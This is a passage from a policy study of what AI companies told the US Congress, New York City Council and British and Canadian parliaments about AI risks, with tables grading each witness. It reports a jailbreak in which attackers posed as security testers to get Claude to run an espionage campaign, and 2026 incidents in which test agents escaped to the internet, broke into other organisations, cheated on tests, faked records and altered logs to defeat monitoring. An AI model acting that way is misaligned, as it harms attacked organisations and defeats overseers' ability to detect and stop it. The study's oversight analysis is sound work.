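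| Disinformation and impersonation | Absent | Proposal (asked) | Absent | Absent | Named (asked) | Absent |
| Job loss | Absent | Named (asked) | Absent | Absent | Proposal (asked) | Absent |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proposal | Proposal | Named |
| Harm to users, especially children | Absent | Named (asked) | Absent | Absent | Named (asked) | Absent |
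| Use of personal data and copyrighted work | Absent | Named (asked) | Absent | Absent | Named (asked) | Named |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Losing the technological lead to a rival state | Named | Named; proposal (asked) | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal |

Altman's entry for loss of control at the hearing is blank, though a generous reader could count his answer to Fetterman as addressing it. He gets the higher mark for disinformation because he supported legal protection against deepfakes, but only after Klobuchar suggested it.

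Clark has marks for harm to users and personal data because he briefly agreed with Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who criticized DeepSeek for writing a blog post that promoted anorexia and for storing users' data in China. Chhabra has a mark for concentration of power because he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI for surveillance and ideological control. He tied misaligned behavior to a proposal but never explained what misaligned behavior was, so it counts only as named.

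## Cybersecurity hearings, December 2025 to June 2026

Before late 2025, AI developers usually mentioned cyberattacks to Congress as one danger among several. Cyberattacks became the main subject after Anthropic announced on November 13, 2025, that it had disrupted a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign run largely by its own model, Claude.

Thirteen days later, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). It also invited Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025). When two of the committee's subcommittees met on December 17, Logan Graham, whose Frontier Red Team at Anthropic tests models for dangerous abilities, testified in Amodei's place, and Royal Hansen, a Google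 vice president for security engineering, testified in Kurian's.

### The espionage campaign

Graham's account appears in the official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. The group had used Claude to target about 30 foreign governments and global companies and had broken into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, roughly what a team of ten could do under one manager. The attackers had deceived Claude by claiming to be running legitimate security tests.

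Graham acknowledged that Claude often made things up, including successes it had not had, so the attackers had to check its results. He also said it used no techniques that were new to security specialists. His account came from Anthropic's own investigation, and he called the comparison with a ten-person team preliminary. Even so, he gave the committee much more to examine than Amodei had given the Senate about biological weapons in 2023.

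Some members described the campaign more as an attack on the United States than Graham had. Representative Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island called it the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Graham had referred to global companies, which may have included American ones, but he did not say so or correct Magaziner.

### What Anthropic and Google made of it

Graham said the campaign proved that skilled state hackers could now get real value from the best AI models. He called it "one data point on a trendline". Two years earlier, models had failed most of his team's basic hacking tasks, but in 2025 they were beating people in some competitions. He also said that every leading developer faced the same problem, which is probably true but was also convenient for Anthropic.

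He also argued that the attackers had used an American model because American models were the best, and that this was why Anthropic could catch them. If China obtained enough advanced chips to build equally good models, he said, "we simply won't see the attacks coming". The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that American companies will notice attacks in time. Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice after the first confirmed attack, even though it already refused customers in China.

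Hansen said little about the campaign and relied on Google's evidence. Google had found malicious software that used a language model while running, for instance to disguise its code. He wrote that hostile groups were "experimenting with" such software but told the hearing that they were "deploying" it. Both times he added that the development was "still nascent". He argued mainly that AI could finally reverse the disadvantage defenders face, which is that they have to succeed every time while attackers need to succeed only once.

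Both men described their companies' safeguards. Anthropic's automated systems had flagged the activity, and people had then investigated it. The company banned the accounts, warned the targets, informed the authorities and other developers, and improved its detection. Google constantly ran simulated attacks on its Gemini models and filtered their inputs and outputs. It had also built one AI system to find software flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them.

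Magaziner thought a request to find weaknesses in a computer system should set off an alarm. But defenders make the same request every day, which Graham called "one of the key issues with cybersecurity". Magaziner then asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards. In reply, Hansen described a security framework Google had published and an industry coalition it had helped found, and no witness proposed a binding rule.

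Graham asked the government for these things:

- a permanent legal basis for CAISI and its testing of models
- formal channels for developers and officials to share information about threats
- continued limits on chip exports to China, which he later called "the single most important structural safeguard we have"
- a list of the critical infrastructure that most needed defending

He presented testing as good for business, saying CAISI's voluntary checks let Anthropic release models "more rapidly". These checks differed greatly from the pass-or-fail tests Amodei had proposed in 2023.

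Hansen asked for less. He supported renewing a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, after a member brought it up. Asked what the Department of Homeland Security should do first with limited money, he said it should modernize old systems. This is standard security advice, and following it would also bring business to Google's cloud division.

### Mythos and the June hearing

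The cybersecurity subcommittee held another hearing on AI on June 4, 2026. By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had shared it with only about 50 large companies, to let them fix their systems first. Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary arrangement giving the government early access to such models. The chair, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, called the models an advantage in the right hands and a weapon in the wrong ones, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

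In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026), who leads Google's threat intelligence group, reported a new case in which a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Google helped the maker fix the flaw before the criminals could use the exploit widely. Joyce called this the only confirmed example so far but expected that other such exploits were already in use.

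She worried that attackers would for a while find flaws faster than defenders could fix them, and that AI agents would let attackers move faster than any human security team. She proposed more automation in response, with AI agents that would probe an organization's own network, decide which flaws mattered, write and install the fixes, and respond to intruders. She wrote that CodeMender "effectively eliminates the human bottleneck".

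Chris Meserole spoke for the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading developers set up to work together on safety and security. Its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said that in nearly three years the Forum had committed more than $10 million to security research and evaluations and had created a system for members to share information about threats. The sum is small for six such companies. He didn't say how many threats the members had told each other about or what they had prevented.

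Meserole also presented the models as both a danger and a defense, since an agent that finds unknown flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. He was especially worried about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a better one. The new model picks up abilities but not safeguards, so a foreign company that copies an American model this way can release a version that refuses nothing. He told the subcommittee that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and he thought distillation was partly responsible.

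He insisted that none of this should have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. This is fair evidence of steady progress in programming. His evidence on hacking was weaker. He cited a few projects that had each found up to about 20 previously unknown flaws, but they differed too much to show a clear trend.

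Another witness, Jack Cable, who runs a company that secures AI-written code, said that developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had found with Mythos and reported. Judging by that figure, AI was helping people find flaws much faster than it was helping to fix them. Cable added that in academic tests even the best models introduced flaws into their own code about a third of the time. He still favored using AI, especially to rewrite whole programs in safer programming languages.

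### Voluntary or required

Magaziner said the country had been lucky that Anthropic warned others about Mythos before releasing it widely. He asked what would stop the next developer from selling such a model to the highest bidder, and whether government vetting should be mandatory. Only Cable answered, and he preferred the voluntary approach (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

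Joyce said more than once that AI was too important not to regulate and "too important not to regulate well", but never said what the rules should require. Her most specific request was for grants to help water and electricity providers defend themselves. She also pointed out that criminals were already writing exploits with older, weaker models, so controls on the newest ones would not be enough.

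Meserole said he would not advocate particular policies, because the Forum has a rule against lobbying. He nonetheless urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than build new institutions, and wanted clearer guidance on antitrust law. He said the Forum's members had discussed how to spot distillation but not how to counter it, because they feared breaking antitrust law.

### The government as attacker

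The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, challenged the idea that the right hands were always American. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, its witness, Guariglia (2026), noted that the government both defends computer systems and breaks into them. The National Security Agency had kept flaws secret so that it could use them for spying, and hostile states and criminals had then exploited some of them. He argued that as AI makes flaws easier to find, they are less likely to stay secret, and the government should report them so that someone can fix them.

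He was at least as worried about surveillance. Americans' privacy had long depended partly on how much work it took to follow someone, and AI could sort through purchased location data and intercepted messages with very little effort. He asked Congress to require warrants and to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. He told the subcommittee that the new executive order did nothing to stop the government from using early access to models to stockpile security flaws.

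No other witness responded to him on this point. The House Committee on Homeland Security majority's summary of the hearing, *ICYMI* (2026), lists him as a witness but quotes only the other three.

### Why the subject suited everyone

Companies could describe cyberattacks more concretely than most other AI risks because they could observe them happening. Graham could give dates and numbers, and reported that the attackers had taken lunch breaks and Chinese national holidays. The attackers were also from outside the company, and although Anthropic's product had carried out most of their espionage campaign, the committee's letter to Amodei commended Anthropic for disclosing it, CyberScoop reported.

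The subject also suited the committee, which oversees the agency that protects civilian networks and had worried about Chinese hackers for years. Republicans could warn about China's ambitions, and Democrats could attack Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips there. The subject suited the companies too, because the remedy included wider use of AI, which they sold. They would have found it much harder to sell AI by warning about job losses or misaligned models.

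Models had become much better at hacking in two years, and criminals and spies were using them, so an honest witness would have talked more about cyberattacks anyway. The convenience of the subject therefore does not mean that the companies exaggerated. It better explains why other risks got so little attention.

### What the hearings left out

Both hearings focused mainly on AI models as tools and on who was using them. No developer's witness explained that a model might break into a system without anyone telling it to. Yet Clark had described Claude's blackmail attempts to another House committee six months before Graham testified.

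A few remarks came close to describing the models themselves as a risk. Graham wrote that his team also tests for "increasing autonomy" in models, but he didn't say why. When Ogles asked the witnesses what kept them up at night, Graham said he feared models doing things too sophisticated for the best human experts to understand. That sounds like a worry about loss of control, but he proposed using models to outpace attackers. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor on the same panel, cited a report that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet. The misbehaving model in Chhabra's testimony that month was also Chinese.

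In June, a month before AI agents escaped from test environments, Joyce recommended keeping agents in separate environments where they could not raise their own permissions or contact untrusted networks. She offered these precautions as protection against tampered software, but they would also help contain a misaligned agent. Meserole similarly wrote that agents fail in "hard-to-predict" ways and need limits on what they can do.

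Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois came closest to asking about this. She asked Guariglia who would be responsible under current law if an autonomous system wrongly shut down part of a city's water supply. Guariglia didn't know, and nobody asked Joyce, whose company was recommending autonomous defenses for critical infrastructure.

### The grid marks

The marks combine prepared statements, spoken testimony and, for Graham and Hansen, written answers after the hearing.

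| Risk | Graham, Dec. 2025 | Hansen, Dec. 2025 | Joyce, June 2026 | Meserole, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Disinformation and impersonation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Job loss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Proposal | Named; proposal (asked) | Named; proposal (asked) | Proposal |
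| Misalignment and loss of control | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harm to users, especially children | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Use of personal data and copyrighted work | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Losing the technological lead to a rival state | Proposal | Named (asked) | Named (asked) | Proposal |

Graham's mark for misalignment is based only on his mention of autonomy testing, which is weak evidence, as it was for Altman in 2023. Under a looser standard, Joyce and Meserole could also receive a mark for misalignment because they advised limiting agents. Hansen's marks for bias and personal data come from a passage listing Google's precautions.

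## Questioning after AI agents escaped tests in July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had reached the internet without permission and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, OpenAI said the models had also broken into accounts on other services. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during tests. The earliest break-in was in April.

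Both companies' problems had started before the House subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity on June 4. Anthropic's first break-in had happened more than a month earlier. OpenAI's agents had first got past its barrier to the internet on May 26, as Representative Greg Casar (2026) of Texas later pointed out in a letter to the company. Members could hardly have learned this by asking better questions in June, because Anthropic had noticed nothing. A team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission in late May, but nobody there had escalated it as serious.

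### What legislators asked for

The leaders of that subcommittee, Delia Ramirez and the Republican Andy Ogles, wrote to Sam Altman on July 31 to ask how OpenAI's models had overcome the controls on them and why the company seemed not to have noticed in time. Ramirez had asked in June who would be responsible if an autonomous system wrongly shut off a city's water. In the letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, they also complained that attackers can get around safeguards against misuse, and that the same safeguards can make a model refuse to help defenders investigate a break-in. The two leaders asked for a briefing, which OpenAI could give without adding anything to the public record.

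Other members wanted public hearings. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," Representative Lori Trahan wrote on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, according to CFO Dive. On August 10, House Democrats sent three letters. Twenty-nine members wrote to Altman and 22 wrote to Dario Amodei (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, Reuters). In the third letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings immediately and said the chief executives of the largest AI companies "should answer questions under oath". They wanted to ask about jobs as well as security, because AI executives had predicted very high unemployment.

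All the signers were Democrats in a Republican-led House, so they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves, and the companies were free to ignore them. A false answer would also have carried less legal risk than one in a committee investigation, because the members were writing on their own.

The letters asked both companies to publish their logs of what the models had done during the incidents. The letter to Altman had more than 23 questions, including whether any model had acted to undermine OpenAI's ability to control future models, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. This was a much more specific question about loss of control than members had usually asked developers at hearings.

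Anthropic had classed its three incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures, saying the models had believed the internet they could reach was simulated. Its published evidence for this was apparently the models' written reasoning. In their letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), the members cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often leaves out what actually drives a model's behavior, and asked Amodei whether the company had tested its explanation in any other way.

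If the models really believed nothing was real, Anthropic could prevent a repeat mainly by securing its tests, but if they only wrote that they believed it, better test environments would hide the problem without solving it.

### What the companies wrote back

Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI on August 31. Neither released its logs, and Casar told both companies that their answers were insufficient.

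Anthropic told the members that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. It had started the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports Casar's suspicion that Anthropic might never have found the break-ins otherwise. Anthropic also said that Claude Mythos 5, one of the three models, had recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar (2026) quoted this passage to Amodei.

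Anthropic may have meant this as evidence of an honest mistake, but as Casar noted, it also describes a model that recognized the danger and then reasoned it away. Engineers can't fix that just by disconnecting a cable. Anthropic had run further experiments on what the models believed, including replaying the runs, which was the right way to answer the members' question. It did not give the members the results, but it committed to an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

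Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Even if Anthropic's claim is true, companies have to test models without some safeguards to learn what the models can do, so dangerous tests will continue.

OpenAI's reply relied heavily on material that was already public, including its August 26 report and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization. The new information was that OpenAI's engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar answered the letter on September 2, which some coverage mistakenly gives as the date of the letter itself.

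People at OpenAI still had to decide whether to pause an activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, described the procedure from the company's August report. Automated alerts paged researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI aimed eventually to have the most severe problems trigger a shutdown without anyone's approval.

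The 30-minute rule addresses a real failure. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and both times the company let its tests continue. Under the rule, staff would need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. But the rule and the planned automatic version both depend on an alert going off, and the investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs. A shutdown system that relies on those records would be vulnerable to the same tampering.

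OpenAI left many questions unanswered. Casar listed among them how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether the company had told law enforcement, and whether, as Reuters had reported, some earlier tests had run with monitoring systems disconnected. Anthropic did not say how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its limits.

Casar asked both companies two questions that neither answered. He asked them to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no engineer could honestly do. He also asked whether they would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before they had adequate guardrails, which they could have answered with a yes or a no.

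### Altman declines the Senate

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 Senate hearings together, sent Altman separate letters in the second week of September. Blumenthal accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the outside investigation and wrote, citing *The New York Times*, that the company had given the investigators data on only a single week (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). Casar had described six days of supervised access to records covering June 26 to July 13, so one of the two may have confused the length of the visit with the period the records covered. On either account, the investigators could not examine what the agents did in May.

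Hawley, who chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee, opened an investigation, so a false answer to him would more clearly be a crime than one to Casar. He sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of October 1, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He said it was reckless of the company to keep testing after it detected problems. "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" he asked Altman in a letter that also drew on warnings by a researcher who had just left Anthropic. In *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI "across the industry". Logan Graham of Anthropic had made a similar argument in December, when he told the House that every leading developer faced the problem his company had just had.

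On September 30, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) names as witnesses a law professor, a security executive, a former OpenAI employee, and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. None of them worked for a frontier developer at the time.

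The senators heard about OpenAI's agents from Chris Painter, METR's president. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that about 1,200 of them had used a shared message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. He said the attack grew out of a larger effort to cheat on the tests, which the agents then spent days trying to conceal. His account of misaligned behavior was far more detailed than any that a developer had given Congress. But it was based on what OpenAI had let METR see, and nobody from OpenAI was there to answer questions about the rest.

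Senators raised Altman's main argument from 2025 in his absence. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters of Michigan said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego of Arizona was less persuaded. He doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet and social media so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

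Altman is the only chief executive confirmed to have responded to these calls for testimony, and he refused. It is unconfirmed whether the head of any other frontier developer testified to Congress between August and early December 2026.

Executives could expect criticism that autumn from Hawley for telling Congress too little about catastrophe, and from Bernie Moreno for saying too much. Moreno, the Ohio Republican who had asked Altman about children in 2025, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026).

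### The New York City Council

The companies did send people to New York, where the City Council met on October 5 as a single committee of all its members to examine the risks of AI. The session lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Council Speaker Julie Menin had a practical reason to hold it, since the council was considering ten AI bills.

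Anthropic sent Graham, who still led its Frontier Red Team. The other three companies sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations at OpenAI; Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation at Meta; and Alice Friend, who directed AI policy at Google. The council had also subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that morning that SpaceXAI had responded, but that Menin's spokesperson did not expect it to send anyone. Press accounts of the company panel mention only the other four companies.

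The witnesses began much as developers usually had in Washington. They said their systems were already improving people's daily lives and that they were intensely focused on safety, according to the Associated Press report *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (ABC News, 2026). Dwyer told the council, "I share your commitment to ensuring that technology is developed safely", and spoke of new cancer treatments. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave the council a much more alarming account the same day.

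Menin then asked each company to put a figure on the risk of the worst catastrophe that AI could cause. Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

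Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and said that OpenAI's commitment to safety was what counted. The New York politics reporter Dan Clark (2026) used Dwyer's first three words, *'I don't know'*, as his headline.

Calling the answer flippant seems unfair. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the council would have learned less from an invented figure than from an admission of ignorance. But Dwyer was wrong that the number doesn't matter. If a 1% chance is unacceptable, a developer has to show that the chance is below 1% before training a model, which requires an estimate. "An extremely strong case" is also a claim about probability. Some people inside the companies were willing to make such estimates. A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance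 of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

The last part of Dwyer's answer went further than the question required. Altman had not mentioned loss of control to senators in May 2025, and in 2023 he had needed prompting to say that the technology could "go quite wrong". Dwyer gave the New York council a condition for training a model, which would apply earlier than a license to sell one. OpenAI had recently acted consistently with this condition when it held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Casar noted this in his September letter to Amodei and asked whether Anthropic would do the same.

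Dwyer did not say who should judge whether a company's case is strong enough. Without an outside judge, the standard depends on the company keeping its word, and OpenAI had kept its tests running in June and July after its own systems flagged them. In 2023 Altman told senators he wanted a government agency and independent auditors to decide. In 2025 he agreed with Ted Cruz that prior government approval would be "disastrous".

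Cahill gave a less substantial answer, saying he did not have a precise framework in front of him for quantifying the risk, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. That suggests Meta might have one, but his answer didn't help the council assess the risk. Menin said it was "troubling at best" that the companies could not quantify such serious risks. News reports of the exchange focus on Dwyer and Cahill and don't record Graham's or Friend's answers. Graham's would be especially useful because his team's job is to find out how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

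The answers the press reported from New York also included few specific safeguards. When Menin pressed for detail about catastrophe, Dwyer appealed to the company's commitment, whereas OpenAI had told Casar and his colleagues about a paging system, a 30-minute limit and a plan for automatic shutdown. In 2023 the written material had been the less specific, roughly the reverse, as Altman's statement was vague about the dangers and he became specific under questioning. Written questions give a company time to collect details, and the members were also asking in August about events that had already happened, while Menin was asking for a forecast.

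### The city's bills

The lead bill would stop businesses from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in New York City unless a third party had validated it. It would also require a "kill switch" that a person can operate. Another bill would let New Yorkers sue when a company's weak safeguards allow people to misuse its system. Others would pay whistleblowers part of any fines and require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

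Parts of this package resemble measures that developers had once asked for. Altman had wanted independent audits before release, and Brad Smith of Microsoft had proposed safety brakes that would let people stop an AI system. OpenAI's shutdown plan differs from the city's switch in that its final version would act before a person could. The two could work together, and the automatic version is probably more useful for fast-moving agents.

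As Chen described it, the lead bill would have done little about the July escapes. It would apply when a company markets, sells or deploys a system in the city, but the models escaped while companies were testing them. A law aimed at that danger would have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories and at the firms they hire, which a city can't easily regulate.

ABC News reported that company representatives were open to some of the council's suggestions, but it did not say which ones. No press account of the hearing reports that any of the four witnesses clearly endorsed or opposed a particular bill.

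Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, asked the panel to name the one guardrail they would resist most and to explain why. In a press release, his office suggested that lawmakers should aim for whatever guardrail the companies named (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). That doesn't quite follow, since a company might resist a rule because it would work or because it is badly designed. The question was still clever, because a witness can't answer it by agreeing that safety matters. The press release does not include any answers.

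### The grid marks

The marks for New York are based on press reports, and those for the companies' letters are based on Reuters and Casar's replies. The table therefore uses "not reported" where earlier tables use "absent". A ten-hour hearing on the risks of AI probably covered several of the categories marked "not reported".

| Statement | Misalignment and loss of control | The other eight risks |
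|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reply, Aug. 24 | Named (asked) | Not reported |
| OpenAI's reply, Aug. 31 | Named (asked) | Not reported |
| Dwyer, Oct. 5 | Named (asked) | Not reported |
| Cahill, Oct. 5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Graham, Oct. 5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Friend, Oct. 5 | Not reported | Not reported |

Anthropic would probably dispute its mark, since it attributed its incidents to badly configured tests, but it gets one because it described a model reasoning its way into an attack that nobody at the company wanted. None of the three marks is the higher one. OpenAI's shutdown system and Dwyer's rule about training are measures for companies to take, and neither comes with a proposal for government action.

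## Evidence to the British and Canadian parliaments

In May 2025, Brad Smith of Microsoft told US senators how to stay ahead of China. Falling behind China was the only risk from the comparison grid that appeared in his prepared statement. Nine months later, a colleague answered a British committee's questions about AI and human rights for over an hour without mentioning China. Microsoft and its products had changed little, so the difference must come mostly from the audience or its questions.

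### How an inquiry works

A British select committee usually holds an inquiry. It publishes its questions, accepts written evidence from anyone until a deadline, then invites some witnesses to answer questions in person, and finally publishes a report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, took submissions on AI until September 5, 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It received more than 70 submissions and held ten oral sessions.

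The government must then answer the committee's report within two months (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), but doesn't have to agree with it.

Committees also gather evidence by letter. Six AI and cloud companies wrote to the Commons Treasury Committee for its inquiry into AI in finance (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). Google (2026) sent the Commons science committee extra information five weeks after testifying.

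A company can put its view on the record in the British and Canadian parliaments without an invitation, which it can't count on in Washington. Readers can also use a committee's final report to compare what companies wanted with what legislators decided after hearing them.

### DeepMind and Microsoft, 2016 to 2018

Microsoft gave evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry on robotics and AI in June 2016, five months before OpenAI's first Senate hearing (*Robotics and artificial intelligence*, 2016). The committee also visited Google DeepMind in London. A House of Lords committee on AI visited DeepMind there on September 13, 2017 (committee page, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*).

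Legislators can learn a lot by talking to researchers where they work. But the company decides what to show them, and a visit doesn't produce the word-for-word record that a hearing does.

The Commons committee's final report, also called *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, has sections on jobs, safety and control, transparency, bias, privacy and liability. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave US senators a similar list in November 2016. His statement looked unusually broad beside Greg Brockman's, but British legislators were already discussing most of those subjects, so the exception was OpenAI's narrower statement. In 2016, the framing of risk seems to have depended more on the company than on the country.

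### Copyright and the House of Lords

British legislators returned to the subject on February 22, 2023, when the Commons science committee questioned Google and Microsoft, almost three months before Sam Altman's first Senate appearance (Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023)). Later that year, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Zoubin Ghahramani, Google DeepMind's vice-president of research, testified in November alongside the head of Aleph Alpha, a German competitor (Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023)).

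OpenAI's written evidence became known mainly for its argument about copyright. OpenAI (2024) said that nobody could train a leading model without using protected work, because copyright now covers almost every kind of human expression. It added that the law did not forbid such training.

The first claim is probably true, but it doesn't answer the main objection from authors and publishers, which was that companies used their work without permission or payment. A company can train on protected work that it has licensed, and OpenAI had already started paying some publishers. Licensing everything might be slow and expensive, but that is a weaker claim than saying that training would be impossible.

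Altman wanted similar freedom from the Senate in May 2025, but argued instead that foreign rivals could use the data. OpenAI chose its argument to suit each country. The Lords committee was not persuaded, and in a later report on copyright it urged the government to support AI built on licensed work and not to weaken the law for "speculative AI gains" (SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*).

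The Lords also differed from the Senate on catastrophic risk. In July 2023, Dario Amodei had asked senators to focus on weapons and other dangers two or three years away. The Lords committee reported in February 2024 that Britain's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It called for more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It also called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", a concern that Josh Hawley and Gary Marcus had raised in the Senate.

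Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, replied on April 17, about two weeks after the usual two-month deadline. Donelan (2024) agreed that AI was bringing significant change.

### Canada's bill

The companies faced a harder test in Ottawa, because Canadian legislators were considering a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It would have required organizations that developed or deployed "high-impact" systems to identify and reduce the risks of those systems. On February 7, 2024, the House of Commons industry committee heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024)).

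Press accounts of the meeting differ in tone. The Logic's *Tech giants to Ottawa* (2024) said all four companies opposed the bill and warned that it would deter Canadians from productive uses of AI. IT World Canada's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada* called most of the criticism polite and reported that several companies wanted Parliament to pass the bill quickly, with clearer definitions and more of the detail left to later regulations.

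The two accounts are compatible, because a company can want a law soon and still dislike the draft. Leaving detail to regulations would make the law easier to update, but the debate over what companies must do would then happen at a stage that gets less public attention.

Meta went further and said it might not bring some products to Canada unless the bill changed. Legislators had reason to take this seriously because Meta had blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada the previous August over a law requiring it to pay publishers.

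Less than five months earlier, Smith had told US senators that Microsoft supported licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses. At that point Blumenthal and Hawley had published only an outline, which gave companies little to object to. The Canadian bill contained definitions and duties that companies could dispute, and when they discussed risk in Ottawa, they mostly said the bill had got it wrong. That probably had more to do with the stage of lawmaking than with Canada, since companies also lobbied over the text of the EU's AI Act.

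### Human rights in London

The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Google on January 21, 2026, and Meta and Microsoft on February 25. Asked for the top three risks, Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, said the rights most often at stake were free expression, privacy and non-discrimination (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025; the transcript's heading gives the wrong year). Rob Sherman, a vice-president and deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, named the same three rights.

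Five weeks before Walden appeared, Royal Hansen told a US House committee about Google's work against hackers. The company picks witnesses to suit the subject. When a British committee asked about creative work, Google sent Roxanne Carter, who leads on AI and copyright in its policy team (UK Parliament). A committee's choice of topic therefore partly determines which risks it hears about.

Google's position on regulation changed much less. Walden said that regulating AI was necessary "but must be done well", and Sandra Joyce told Congress nearly the same thing in June. Walden wanted each sector's existing regulator to handle AI in its own field.

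Microsoft's witness, Ginny Badanes, listed five risks that an outside assessment had identified as the company's most important for human rights:

- bias and false answers
- misuse and unsafe deployment
- working conditions in the AI supply chain
- environmental damage
- unequal access to AI

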